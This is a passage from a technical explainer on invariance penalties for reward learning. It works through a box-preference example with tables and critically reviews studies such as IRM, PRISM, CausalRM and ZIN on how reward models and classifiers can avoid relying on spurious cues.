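The example below applies the numbers from Arjovsky and colleagues' main image experiment to preferences between boxes. Size "agrees" with a preference when the preferred box is the larger one, and colour "agrees" when it is the red one. Given the preference, whether size agrees is independent of whether colour agrees.

| | Warehouse 1 | Warehouse 2 | Pooled |
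|---|---|---|---|
| Size agrees with the preference | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Colour agrees with the preference | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| Best log-odds for size | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Best log-odds for colour | 1.39 | 2.20 | 1.73 |

The best log-odds is the lead in score at which Bradley and Terry's formula gives the observed frequency. For size, it is ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10 at both warehouses.

If ordinary training can use only one of the two features, it picks colour, which gives an average loss of 0.423 per comparison against 0.562 for size. Judging each rule by its worst environment would also favour colour, because a colour rule fitted to the first warehouse has a loss of 0.500 there and less at the second. But the best weight on colour is 1.39 at one warehouse and 2.20 at the other, while the best weight on size is 1.10 at both.

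### The gradient penalty

The constraint is hard to enforce directly because checking it means training a new classifier in every environment each time Φ changes. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replace it with a penalty:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_e \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big\lVert \nabla_{w \mid w=1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\rVert^2 \Big]$$

Φ is the whole predictor, so its output is the score itself, and w is a dummy multiplier fixed at 1. The gradient measures how much scaling all the scores up or down could reduce the loss in environment e. If it is zero in every environment, rescaling would not reduce the loss in any of them. The weight λ sets how much ordinary accuracy is given up in training to keep these gradients small.

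The penalty uses a gradient because the distance between w and the best classifier in each environment depends on the scale at which the representation stores the cue. Suppose Φ stores colour multiplied by a small number c. The best weight on this feature is proportional to 1/c, so the distance grows without limit as c approaches zero and falls towards zero as c grows. If the distance were the penalty, the model could reduce it by magnifying the cue. The gradient changes smoothly with c and has a minimum where the cue is gone. The multiplier w also has to stay fixed, because otherwise the model could shrink Φ and enlarge w, which would reduce the penalty without changing any prediction.

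In the example, a rule based on one feature gives the preferred box a lead of s when the feature agrees and −s when it does not. If the feature agrees with probability p, the loss with multiplier w and its slope at w = 1 are

$$R(w) = -p \log \sigma(ws) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-ws), \qquad R'(1) = s\,\big(\sigma(s) - p\big)$$

For a colour rule fitted to the pooled data, s is 1.73 and σ(s) is 0.85. The slope is 1.73 × (0.85 − 0.80) = 0.087 at the first warehouse and 1.73 × (0.85 − 0.90) = −0.087 at the second. Shrinking the scores would therefore lower the loss at the first warehouse, and stretching them would lower it at the second. The squared slope is about 0.0075 at both. For the size rule, the slope is 1.10 × (0.75 − 0.75) = 0 at both.

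With the penalty, the colour rule's loss is 0.423 + 0.0075λ per environment and the size rule's is 0.562. The size rule therefore has the lower loss once λ exceeds 0.140 / 0.0075, or about 19. If colour later reverses and agrees with the preference in only 10% of comparisons, the colour rule is right in that 10%, while the size rule is right in 75%.

A real model can use both features, which makes its position harder to dislodge.

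| Rule | Loss | Penalty per environment | Accuracy in training | Accuracy after colour reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size only (1.10) | 0.562 | 0 | 75% | 75% |
| Colour only (1.73) | 0.423 | 0.0075 | 85% | 10% |
| Both (1.10 and 1.73) | 0.354 | 0.0033 | 85% | 10% |

The combined rule has a lower loss and a smaller penalty than colour alone, so λ must exceed about 62 before size alone beats it. The combined rule is no more accurate than colour alone because colour has the larger weight and determines the prediction whenever the two disagree. For any finite λ, the best rule still puts some weight on colour, because a small weight on colour reduces the loss in proportion to that weight, while the penalty grows only with its square. As λ increases, the weight on colour approaches zero, since only two weighted sums of size and colour have zero penalty at both warehouses. One is the size rule,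 and the other gives every box a score of zero. The ordinary loss rules out the second, which has a loss of 0.693.

Arjovsky and colleagues tested the method on MNIST digit images, which they labelled as low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9). They flipped a quarter of the labels at random and coloured each digit red or green so that colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment. They trained small neural networks and averaged the results over ten runs.

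| Training method | Accuracy in training | Accuracy with colour reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariance penalty | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |

With the penalty, a network came within about 6 points of the accuracy of one trained without colour, although the penalty did not specify colour as the cue to remove. The penalty lowered accuracy on the training environments by nearly 17 points, because colour does predict the labels there. The resulting network was not perfectly invariant, especially at extreme scores, where there were few examples for estimating a difference between environments.

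This 2019 experiment is close to the best case for the method, with one planted cue whose strength differs between environments and an intended feature whose strength stays the same. Arjovsky and colleagues' proof for linear models requires a number of environments that grows with the number of inputs, and they could not extend it to non-linear models. Two environments were enough in the image test, but this does not show that two would be enough for other tasks.

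### Experts as environments

Demonstrations for reward learning often come from different people, which gives a natural way to divide the data into environments. Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024), in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, treat each expert as an environment. They assume that the experts all perform the same task nearly optimally and differ only in their preferences. Suppose several people drive to the same destination, and most of the recordings come from a driver who likes the north road. A reward function fitted to the pooled recordings may assign reward for being on the north road. A policy trained on that reward function will have little guidance if the road closes.

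Their starting point is *maximum entropy* inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that an expert follows a trajectory ξ with a probability that grows exponentially with its reward. The reward is a weighted sum of features, ψᵀφ(ξ), where a neural network can compute the features φ. The log-probability of a trajectory is ψᵀφ(ξ) − log Z(ψ), where Z adds up exp(ψᵀφ) over all possible trajectories. The invariance penalty is the squared gradient of the average log-probability with respect to ψ, and the gradient has two parts. The first term contributes the average of φ over expert e's recordings. The second contributes

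$$\nabla_\psi \log Z(\psi) = \frac{\sum_\xi \varphi(\xi)\, e^{\psi^\top \varphi(\xi)}}{\sum_\xi e^{\psi^\top \varphi(\xi)}}$$

which is the average of φ over the trajectories that the model itself predicts, or in other words over the behaviour of a policy that follows the learned reward. The penalty for expert e is therefore the squared gap between two averages:

$$D_e = \Big\lVert \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert } e}[\varphi(\xi)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}[\varphi(\xi)] \Big\rVert^2$$

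If one driver always uses the north road and another never does, the feature "used the north road" averages 1 for the first and 0 for the second. A single policy has only one average, at best 0.5, which leaves a squared gap of 0.25 for each driver. The feature "arrived" averages 1 for both, so the policy can match it exactly. Training can reduce the remaining penalty only by making φ depend less on the road.

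This criterion is stricter than the one in the box example, where red could be more common at one warehouse as long as it was equally good evidence at both. Here the averages have to match. If one driver starts further away, that driver's average distance travelled will be higher even though both are trying to keep it short, and the penalty will count against an intended feature. Simulating the policy from each driver's own starting point would avoid this problem. Arjovsky and colleagues similarly criticised methods that match the distribution of features across environments, because the distribution of a real cause can also change.

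Ovinnikov and colleagues first tested the penalty on a small grid where the agent must travel from the bottom left corner to the top right. Three groups of experts each took a different route, and one group supplied far more recordings than the others. (The paper's text gives 40, 10 and 1 trajectories, but a caption gives 400, 25 and 3.) Without the penalty, the learned reward followed the recorded routes too closely and partly failed to give a useful policy. An ordinary penalty on large weights didn't fix this. With the invariance penalty, the reward took all the routes into account, and it improved as λ rose from 0.01 to 0.05. In a second grid, five groups of 50 trajectories each moved horizontally towards a goal, and only the penalised reward increased steadily in that direction. The evidence from both grids is a visual comparison of reward maps, without a numerical score.

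Adding up all trajectories is impossible for larger problems, so they used an *adversarial* method. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the experts' movements from the policy's, and its output serves as the reward. The invariance penalty applies to the discriminator's loss for each expert separately. They tested this on five simulated robots learning to move. After learning a reward, they changed the physics of the simulation and trained a new policy from scratch on that reward. The table shows the true reward these policies achieved after a random change in body mass, using AIRL, one of three adversarial algorithms they tried. The smoothness penalty limits how quickly the reward can change with its input and does not distinguish between experts.

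| Robot | Expert | No penalty | Smoothness penalty | Invariance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,168 | 581 | 1,194 | 1,880 |
| Walker2d | 3,565 | −3 | 3,388 | 4,163 |
| Hopper | 3,120 | 78 | 3,383 | 3,335 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,341 | 2,046 | 4,389 | 4,478 |
| Humanoid | 4,774 | 4,452 | 1,789 | 5,108 |

The improvement over no penalty is very large for Walker2d and Hopper, but the smoothness penalty achieves most of it too, so that part cannot be due to comparing experts. The invariance penalty's lead over the smoothness penalty is clear only for Humanoid. For Ant and Walker2d, the results varied so much that the lead is about the size of its standard error, assuming the published spreads are standard deviations over the five training runs. Across all three algorithms and four kinds of physical change, the invariance penalty had the highest average in 55 of 60 comparisons, a stronger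 result than any single row.

Part of that record comes from how Ovinnikov and colleagues chose λ. They tried five strengths of the invariance penalty, including zero, and three of the smoothness penalty, then reported the settings that performed best for each robot. If no penalty made any difference, a setting with the invariance penalty would still come first in 34 to 48 of the 60 comparisons, depending on whether they also tried the two penalties together, because there were more such settings to choose from. The observed 55 is higher, but the comparisons are far from independent because they share robots and demonstrations. A more practical problem is that the choice relied on the true reward, which nobody has in a real application of inverse reinforcement learning. They say the method's main limitation is that λ depends on the data and the task, and they have no automatic way to set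 it.

The locomotion experiments also do not test the assumption that experts share a goal, because all the demonstrations for a robot came from one pretrained policy, with random noise added to its action at each step with probability 0.3. These experts differ only in their mistakes, whereas two human caregivers might also differ in how much they value speed or gentleness. If only one caregiver moves the spoon gently, the average for gentleness differs between the two, and the penalty treats gentleness just as it treats the north road. The method can find what experts agree on, but it cannot distinguish differences in habit from differences in values.

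### Reward models for language

Preference data for chatbots are rarely divided into useful environments, so two recent methods are designed to make a reward model invariant without them. The methods take opposite approaches, and only one works when nobody has named the cue.

PRISM, the method Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) developed in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, requires a list of cues in advance. A simple program measures each answer's length and the variety of its vocabulary, and GPT-4o rates attributes such as sycophancy and creativity from 0 to 10. The list even includes helpfulness, which is the intended feature for most chatbots.

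PRISM changes the ordinary loss in two places. Write Δr for the preferred answer's lead in reward and Φⱼ for the measured value of cue j. The loss for a comparison is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\Delta r - \lambda_1 K\big), \qquad K = \sum_j \alpha_j \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lVert \Phi_j(\text{preferred}) - \Phi_j(\text{rejected}) \rVert^2}{\omega_j^2}\Big)$$

where the weights αⱼ add up to 1 and ωⱼ sets the scale on which differences in cue j count. K is 1 when the two answers match on every cue and close to 0 when they are far apart. The loss therefore demands a larger lead for pairs that the cues cannot tell apart, which are the pairs where the model has to learn something else. The second change adds a term for each batch of answers, λ₂ times the sum of the squared correlations between the reward and each cue.

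The first change is probably too weak to matter much. Ye and colleagues raised λ₁ from 0.01 to 0.1 during training and then reduced it to 0.06. For two answers with equal rewards, even a λ₁ of 0.1 increases the pair's influence on the training step only from 0.50 to 0.525. The correlation term is more likely to explain any effect on the named cues, because it acts directly on the scores and a model cannot reduce it by shrinking the scores.

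PRISM's results are modestly positive. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, it scored 87.8 against 87.0 for the next best method with the same base model, Llama-3 8B. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model on that base averages 84.7 over the test's four categories, though its overall score is also given as 83.6. On RM-Bench, which has subtler differences in content and style, PRISM scored 71.0 against 70.1 for the runner-up. But on the hardest third of RM-Bench it was right only 46.9% of the time, worse than guessing, while another model reached 53.0%. These comparisons mix models with different training data, so a lead of about one point is weak evidence for the method.

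On RM-Bench, PRISM's reward had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy, whereas an ordinary reward model's scores correlated strongly with length. This shows that PRISM can suppress a cue that it measures, but zero may not be the right target for length, since people sometimes want longer answers. Ye and colleagues also trained on eight preference datasets that could have served as separate environments, but PRISM pools them.

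CausalRM needs neither a list of cues nor a partition. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, split the language model's internal summary of an answer into two parts. The reward depends only on the first part, which they call causal, and the second is supposed to absorb irrelevant properties such as length. Besides the ordinary preference loss, the training has three kinds of terms:

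- An *information limit* on each part discourages it from storing more than it needs.
- A *reconstruction* term requires the two parts together to contain enough to rebuild the original summary.
- An *adversary*, a small extra network, tries to predict the preference from the second part, and the training changes the second part to make the adversary fail.

These terms do not separate a correlated cue from the intended feature. In the box example, colour predicts the preference 85% of the time. If the second part stored colour, the adversary would predict the preference well, so training pushes colour out of it. The reconstruction term requires colour to be stored somewhere, so it ends up in the first part, which determines the reward. The information limit on the first part could force out a feature, but dropping size would hurt prediction less, because size is the less predictive of the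 two. The adversary keeps useful information out of the second part, but it has no access to evidence of whether that information is useful for the right reason.

In the experiments, CausalRM did better than this argument suggests. The table shows how often reward models ranked a pair of answers correctly, averaged over three runs. InfoRM, an earlier method, has an information limit but no second part and no adversary.

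| Reward model | Maths, same source | Maths, other tests | Dialogue, same source | Dialogue, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.9% | 83.0% | 70.6% | 59.7% |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 82.5% | 70.8% | 59.8% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 85.6% | 72.3% | 62.3% |

The gains are 2 to 3 points, and on the other tests they are no larger than a generally better model might produce. They carried over to the policies. On maths tests from other sources, a policy trained with CausalRM got 89.6% of answers right, compared with 83.1% for ordinary training and 49.9% for InfoRM, whose policy collapsed. GoalRM, which learns its representation by contrasting preferred with rejected answers, reached 88.5%. CausalRM's reward also barely changed with the length of a maths answer, whereas the other models tended to give longer answers lower rewards.

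In the most relevant test, Yang and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones in the dialogue training data. The phrase then appears in only one of the two answers in 68% of pairs, and in those pairs it is in the preferred answer 94% of the time. In the test data, they added it to 30% of all answers regardless of quality. On test pairs from the same source, the ordinarily trained model scored 11.4 points lower than a model trained on clean data. The drop was 8.9 points for GoalRM, 4.0 for InfoRM and 1.7 for CausalRM. A model that followed the phrase whenever it appeared in just one answer, and otherwise judged as well as before, would lose about 9 points.

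CausalRM relied little on a cue that was highly predictive in training, although nothing in its loss identifies the cue. InfoRM's result suggests that the information limit accounts for much of the effect, but it is unclear why this limit would discard such a good predictor. The outcome may depend on how the base language model represents a fixed opening phrase. If so, the result might not extend to cues like length or flattery, which are spread across the whole answer.

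## When does an invariance penalty keep the wrong cue?

The penalty removed colour in the warehouse example only because colour's rate of agreement with the preference differed between the warehouses, at 80% of comparisons in one and 90% in the other. Suppose instead that colour agrees in 90% at both, while size still agrees in 75%.

| Rule | Loss | Penalty | Accuracy in training | Accuracy after colour reverses |
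|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size only (1.10) | 0.562 | 0 | 75% | 75% |
| Colour only (2.20) | 0.325 | 0 | 90% | 10% |
| Both (1.10 and 2.20) | 0.277 | 0 | 90% | 10% |

The best weight on colour is now the same at both warehouses, so all three rules have a penalty of zero. The rule that uses both features has the lowest total loss at every λ, and it is wrong nine times out of ten if colour reverses. More warehouses would not help if they painted their boxes the same way. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2023) makes the general point that, even with a complete environment partition, no learning algorithm can tell a cue from the intended feature if the cue has the same link to the label in every training environment.

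A small difference between environments is better than none, but the required λ grows with the inverse square of the difference. If colour agrees in 84% of comparisons at one warehouse and 86% at the other, λ must exceed about 1,550, instead of 62, before size alone beats the rule that uses both features. A penalty that strong also punishes chance differences. With 1,000 comparisons per warehouse, the share in which size agrees will typically differ by chance by about 2 percentage points between warehouses, as much as the real difference in colour.

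Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) worked through a case of this in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*. In box terms, size agrees with the preference in 75% of comparisons at three warehouses, and colour agrees in 90%, 80% and 70%. The penalty leads to the size rule. They then moved each figure by at most half a point, as sampling might, so that size agreed in 75.5%, 74.5% and 74.9%. When the gradient had to be exactly zero at every warehouse, the only solution gave every box a score of zero. A moderate λ allows for such noise, but nobody has a principled way to choose one.

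### More cues than environments

A model can combine several cues so that their changes between warehouses cancel. Suppose the preferred box tends to be redder and glossier than the other. At the first warehouse its average lead is 1.0 in redness and 0.5 in gloss, and at the second it is 0.5 in redness and 1.0 in gloss. Each lead varies independently around its average with a standard deviation of 1. Neither cue is stable, but their sum averages 1.5 at both warehouses, so a rule based on the sum has no penalty. Size again agrees with the preference in 75% of comparisons.

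| Rule | Penalty | Accuracy in training | Accuracy after both cues reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size only | 0 | 75% | 75% |
| Redness plus gloss | 0 | 86% | 14% |
| Size, and redness plus gloss | 0 | 88% | 23% |

A third warehouse would expose the trick unless its two averages also happened to add up to 1.5. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, proved how many environments this takes in general. Their model makes four assumptions:

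- The label y is +1 with the same probability in every environment, and −1 otherwise.
- Given the label, the invariant features follow a normal distribution with mean y·μ_c and the same variance in every environment. The d_e *environmental* features follow a normal distribution with mean y·μ_e, and both μ_e and the variance can differ between environments. All features are independent of each other once the label is fixed.
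- The learner receives a linear function of these features, from which it is possible to recover them.
- The learner knows the environment of each example and has unlimited examples from each of the E environments.

By the theorem, if there are more environments than environmental features (E > d_e), then, apart from degenerate cases, every linear representation that satisfies the invariance constraint with a non-zero classifier ignores all the environmental features. If E ≤ d_e and the vectors μ_e are linearly independent, some linear representation satisfies the constraint, uses environmental features, and has both a lower error rate and a lower logistic loss than the best rule based on the invariant features alone. In that case, the best invariant rule is not the optimum of the constrained problem.

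Two warehouses are enough to rule out one cue but not two. When the number of environments E is no larger than the number of environmental features d_e, d_e + 1 − E independent combinations of those features can survive. With 1,000 environmental features and ten environments, that is 991. Rosenfeld and colleagues also show that, if the surviving combination predicts the label well enough, a rule that uses no invariant feature can satisfy the constraint and make fewer errors than the invariant rule. The second row of the table is an example.

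This condition is milder than the one Arjovsky and colleagues gave for linear models, which depends on the total number of inputs, but most datasets still don't meet it. A collection of chatbot comparisons might come from a few dozen groups of annotators, while the answers have far more incidental properties, such as length, tone, formatting and vocabulary. The theorem assumes the worst case, though, and a person reading the same data might know that only two or three of those properties matter.

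More environments do not help non-linear models in the same way. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only invariant features where the training data are dense and behaves like an ordinarily trained model everywhere else. With many environmental features, almost no training example falls outside the dense regions. In a simplified version of their theorem, with 1,000 environmental features and a moderate setting of its free parameter (ε = 1.5), about 3 in 10¹⁴ do, so the penalty is practically zero and no realistic data set would reveal the problem. In a new environment whose averages are far enough from all the training averages, nearly every example falls outside the dense regions, so the predictor relies on the cues and is wrong almost every time if they have also reversed strongly enough.

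The construction shows that a bad solution with an excellent training score exists, but it does not show that training finds it. Kamath and colleagues point out that the construction relies on environments that barely overlap, which lets the representation in effect memorise each one. This is harder when environments share most of their inputs.

### Extra solutions to the gradient condition

The practical penalty is weaker than the original principle because it compares the model's scores only with rescaled versions of those scores. Kamath and colleagues found simple cases where the penalty increases the model's reliance on a cue that the principle excludes.

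In box terms, size agrees with the preference in 90% of comparisons at both warehouses, and colour agrees in 80% at one and 75% at the other. The model predicts +1 or −1 with a squared loss. Let a be the score in favour of the larger box when it is the red one, and b the score when it is the blue one. If colour agrees with the preference with probability q, the gradient is zero when

$$(0.1+0.8q)\,a^2 + (0.9-0.8q)\,b^2 = (q-0.1)\,a + (0.9-q)\,b$$

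Both sides are linear in q, so a pair (a, b) that satisfies the equation at two warehouses satisfies it at every warehouse, and adding more warehouses rules out no solutions. Four solutions hold for every q. One scores every box zero, one ignores colour (a = b = 0.8), and the other two, (0.96, 0.29) and (0.29, 0.96), depend on colour. When λ is very large, the penalty selects whichever of the four has the lowest training loss.

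| Training method | Score if the larger box is red (a) | Score if the larger box is blue (b) | Training loss | Loss when colour agrees in only 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.156 | about 0.3 |
| Original principle | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.180 | 0.18 |
| Practical penalty, very large λ | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.159 | 0.38 |

The practical penalty makes the score depend more on colour than ordinary training does. The difference in score between red and blue is 0.66 with the penalty and 0.49 with ordinary training, and the dependence on colour grows steadily as λ rises. Training on more warehouses leads to the same solution as long as colour agrees with the preference in more than about 72% of comparisons on average.

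All three rules favour the larger box in every comparison, so an accuracy test would not distinguish them. The difference matters for a reward model because a policy is trained to get high scores, and the third rule rewards it most strongly for finding red boxes.

Solving the equation for other strengths of the intended feature shows that the two colour-dependent solutions exist only if size agrees with the preference in more than about 85% of comparisons. They therefore don't exist in Arjovsky and colleagues' 75% example, and the penalty can fail this way only when the intended feature is reliable. The threshold is for squared loss, but Kamath and colleagues found the same kind of failure with logistic loss when the intended feature agreed in 95% of examples and the cue in 90% and 80%.

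They then trained neural networks on coloured digits, 100 times per method with random settings. On the original task, the penalty clearly beat ordinary training on the reversed test. In the counterexample the two methods did about equally badly, so the penalty lost its advantage but was not worse, as the theory had predicted. A network that processed the digit and its colour separately, which is closer to the theory, showed the failure more clearly.

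Kamath and colleagues also found that the original experiment had favoured the penalty. Arjovsky and colleagues had chosen the penalty's settings using accuracy in both the training and reversed environments, but had chosen the settings for ordinary training arbitrarily. When Kamath and colleagues selected a network using only the training environments, even on the original task, it had a higher test loss than a model that always outputs zero. The 66.9% accuracy that Arjovsky and colleagues reported with colour reversed is therefore optimistic for anyone who has no data from the shifted environment to tune on.

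### Pooled data

Often nobody has recorded which environment each example came from. *ZIN* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) proves that the pooled data then cannot identify the intended feature without further assumptions. Its example has the same numbers as the warehouses. In world A, people care about size and the colour cue varies. In world B, people care about colour, and size merely accompanies their choices.

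| | World A, warehouse 1 | World A, warehouse 2 | World B, warehouse 1 | World B, warehouse 2 | Pooled, either world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size agrees with the preference | 75% | 75% | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| Colour agrees with the preference | 80% | 90% | 85% | 85% | 85% |

The two worlds have the same joint frequencies as well as the same two averages. Size and colour both agree with the preference in 63.75% of the pooled comparisons, only colour agrees in 21.25%, only size in 11.25%, and neither in 3.75%. A learner that receives only the pooled comparisons must produce the same reward function in both worlds, and that function relies on the wrong feature in at least one of them. Lin and colleagues prove that a similar alternative world exists for essentially any pooled data in which a cue is related to the label.

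Both worlds consist of coloured digits, and each method was tested with the unstable feature agreeing with the label only 10% of the time. EIIL and LfF are earlier methods that need no partition.

| Method | Receives the partition | Test accuracy, digit shape is the intended feature | Test accuracy, colour is the intended feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | no | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Invariance penalty | yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |
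| EIIL | no | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| LfF | no | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| Ordinary training on the intended feature alone | no | 72.1% | 85.0% |

EIIL matches the penalty on the first task without a partition, but on the second task it discards the feature that determines the label.

These methods replace the partition with an assumption. EIIL first trains an ordinary model and then sorts the examples into environments in which that model's predictions are unstable, which works if the model relied mainly on the cue. LfF gives more weight to examples that a deliberately biased model gets wrong, on the assumption that cues are easier to learn than the intended feature. HRM groups similar examples and assumes that cues differ more between the groups than the intended feature does. These assumptions are often reasonable. For example, a photograph's background is probably easier to learn than the shape of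 a bird. But the data cannot confirm them, and for human preferences the easy feature may be the one people want.

For graph data such as molecules, Chen, Bian and colleagues instead assume that the cue is either more strongly related to the label than the intended feature in every environment, or more weakly related in every environment. They say that this resolves the example of Lin and colleagues, but the assumption does not appear to be enough by itself. The cue is colour in world A, where it is the stronger feature at both warehouses, and size in world B, where it is the weaker feature at both, so both worlds satisfy the assumption. Their method also needs an assistant model that is sensitive to the cue, and this requirement distinguishes the two worlds.

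*ZIN* fixes the problem by using *side information*, a variable Z that accompanies every example, such as the date or place of collection. One network uses Z to sort the examples into a chosen number of environments. The penalty measures how much better separate classifiers for each environment would do than the shared classifier. The sorting network is trained to maximise this penalty, while the main model is trained to minimise the sum of its ordinary loss and the penalty. If the boxes' colours changed over the years, sorting by date would reveal that colour is an unstable cue.

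The side information has to meet two conditions:

- Once the intended feature is known, Z must give no further information about the label, however the network sorts the examples. If people's taste for large boxes changed over the same years, sorting by date would make size look unstable too.
- For every cue, some way of sorting by Z must change the cue's link to the label. If colour never changed over time, the date would be useless.

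Lin and colleagues prove that these conditions are sufficient, and that violating either can lead to the wrong features. The proof covers selecting features from a list and extends to linear combinations, but not to general neural networks. The first condition also rules out sorting the examples by their labels, or giving each example its own weight, as EIIL does.

In one simulation, a cue's agreement with the label fell from 99.9% in the first half of a period to 70% in the second. In the worst test environment, ordinary training scored 57.3%, *ZIN* scored 85.4% using the date alone, and the invariance penalty with the true partition scored 85.5%.

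A more realistic task was to recognise smiles in photographs of celebrities when smiling was correlated with gender. The side information was annotations such as "young" or "eyeglasses". With one annotation, the worst-case accuracy was 47.6%, no better than ordinary training. It rose to 63.5% with four annotations and 67.3% with seven, compared with 75.0% for a partition based on gender itself. It therefore took several variables, each loosely related to gender, to get most of the benefit of using gender directly. In a third task, classifying land cover from satellite data, location worked better than climate (66.1% against 62.5% on a new continent). Lin and colleagues explain this by the first condition, since climate partly determines what grows on the land.

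### Networks that fit every label

The gradient penalty is almost zero in every environment once a network ranks all its training comparisons correctly by a wide margin, whichever features it uses. If the network scores the preferred box m higher than the other in every comparison, the slope of the loss with respect to the multiplier w is −m·σ(−m). At m = 10 this slope is −0.00045. The penalty is its square, about 2 × 10⁻⁷, so even λ = 100 adds only 0.00002 to the loss.

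A rule based on size and colour could not reach this state, because neither feature agrees with every preference. A large network can reach it by using colour and memorising the exceptions, for instance from a scratch on one box. Lin and colleagues cite reports that the penalty works less well in large networks, and research that attributes this largely to overfitting. Two proposed remedies are to force the network to use few of its connections and to reweight the training examples.

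Applying a strong penalty from the start prevents memorisation but can also prevent learning, since a model that outputs zero for every input also has no penalty. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, analysed a small image network and proved that a heavy penalty applied from a random start stops it learning either the intended feature or the cue, however many environments there are. When the penalty followed a period of ordinary training, it strengthened the intended feature and weakened the cue. Ordinary training learns both features, the stronger one faster, and the penalty mostly selects among features the network has already learned. Accuracy on the shifted test therefore depends heavily on whether ordinary training lasts long enough for the network to learn the intended feature well.

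### Tests on benchmarks and on planted cues

In a large 2021 comparison of methods for generalising to new environments, including the invariance penalty, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that well-tuned ordinary training, with the models and augmentation of the time, did as well as the best of them. The penalty also had no consistent advantage on WILDS, a 2021 collection of tasks whose data differ naturally between hospitals, regions, users and the like. A study of language inference by Dranker, He and Belinkov in the same year suggested a reason. The penalty helped little when the environments were natural genres of text, and more when the researchers built environments that differed in the strength of a known cue.

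These results are now old, but newer evidence mostly supports the explanation. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) used three methods to plant cues in three text classification tasks: predicting whether readers found a book review helpful, identifying the topic of a news article, and deciding whether a film description belongs to a thriller or a romance.

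- A *label-generated* cue follows from the label. The researchers inserted a word such as "moon" or "sun" throughout the text, and it matched the label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other.
- A *confounded* cue shares a hidden cause with the label. The inserted word tracked this cause, with 1% errors in one environment and 10% in the other.
- A *selected* cue comes from the choice of examples. For instance, the researchers kept mostly long descriptions of romances and short descriptions of thrillers.

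They then reversed each cue completely in the test. The table shows per cent accuracy on the reversed test, first for ordinary training and then for the penalty. The brackets show the penalty's effect on accuracy in the original environments.

| Origin of the cue | Book reviews | News topics | Film genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-generated | 11.7 → 67.2 (−5.6) | 41.7 → 79.8 (−4.1) | 14.7 → 72.8 (−2.2) |
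| Confounded | 50.1 → 63.8 (−3.6) | 24.4 → 69.9 (−11.7) | 62.2 → 69.1 (−2.2) |
| Selected | 54.4 → 72.1 (−5.5) | 75.6 → 83.6 (−4.5) | 20.9 → 70.1 (−7.8) |

In all nine settings, the penalty raised accuracy on the reversed test, by 6.9 to 58.1 points, and lowered accuracy in the original environments, by 2.2 to 11.7 points. Whether the penalty is worth using depends on how far the cue will shift, and a complete reversal is the shift that favours it most. In the warehouse example, the penalty helps only where colour agrees with the preference less often than size does, which is in 75% of comparisons.

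The results for confounded cues are also less secure than they appear in the table. Grunenwald and colleagues report a separate sweep over four values of λ and four levels of label noise, in which ordinary training did better than the penalty on confounded cues in every combination, on all three datasets. They nevertheless describe the penalty as better throughout and don't explain the discrepancy. They also chose λ = 100 because it did well on shifted tests, the same advantage that Kamath and colleagues had criticised.

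Their results are consistent with the arithmetic above. They kept the cue's average strength fixed, at 85% agreement for two of the three kinds, and varied how much its strength differed between the two environments. With no difference, the penalty gave the same result as ordinary training. A small difference was often enough for the penalty to start working, and accuracy on the reversed test tended to rise as the difference grew. Each environment held between 35,000 and 51,000 texts, so chance differences were much smaller than in a batch of 1,000 comparisons.

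These experiments avoid the problem of memorisation by freezing the language model (DistilBERT, a small model from 2019) and training only a linear layer on top of it. The researchers also constructed all the environments. The results show that the penalty can work when its assumptions hold, but they provide little evidence about fully trained language models or naturally occurring environments.

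A second set of experiments used cues that language models already associate with meaning. In short biographies, gender correlates with profession. The researchers resampled the biographies so that gender was typical for the profession in 99% of one environment and 80% of the other, then reversed the correlation in the test. Averaged over ten pairs of professions, accuracy rose from 43% to 79%. For the closest pair, attorney and paralegal, it rose from 8% to 47%, still slightly worse than guessing.

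They inserted a name into only 5% of the film reviews, putting Morgan Freeman mostly in positive reviews and Adam Sandler mostly in negative ones. The name matched the sentiment in all of these reviews in one environment and in 85% of them in the other. The table shows accuracy on a test that mixes unaltered reviews with reviews containing helpful and misleading names, and how many points a misleading name lowered accuracy.

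| Training | Accuracy, mixed test | Cost of a misleading name, negative reviews | Cost of a misleading name, positive reviews | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.9% | 22.1 | 15.1 | 18.6 |
| λ = 10 | 74.5% | 17.9 | 11.4 | 14.6 |
| λ = 50 | 73.2% | 13.4 | 3.1 | 8.2 |
| λ = 75 | 72.6% | 12.4 | −0.1 | 6.1 |
| λ = 100 | 70.4% | 14.8 | −5.1 | 4.9 |

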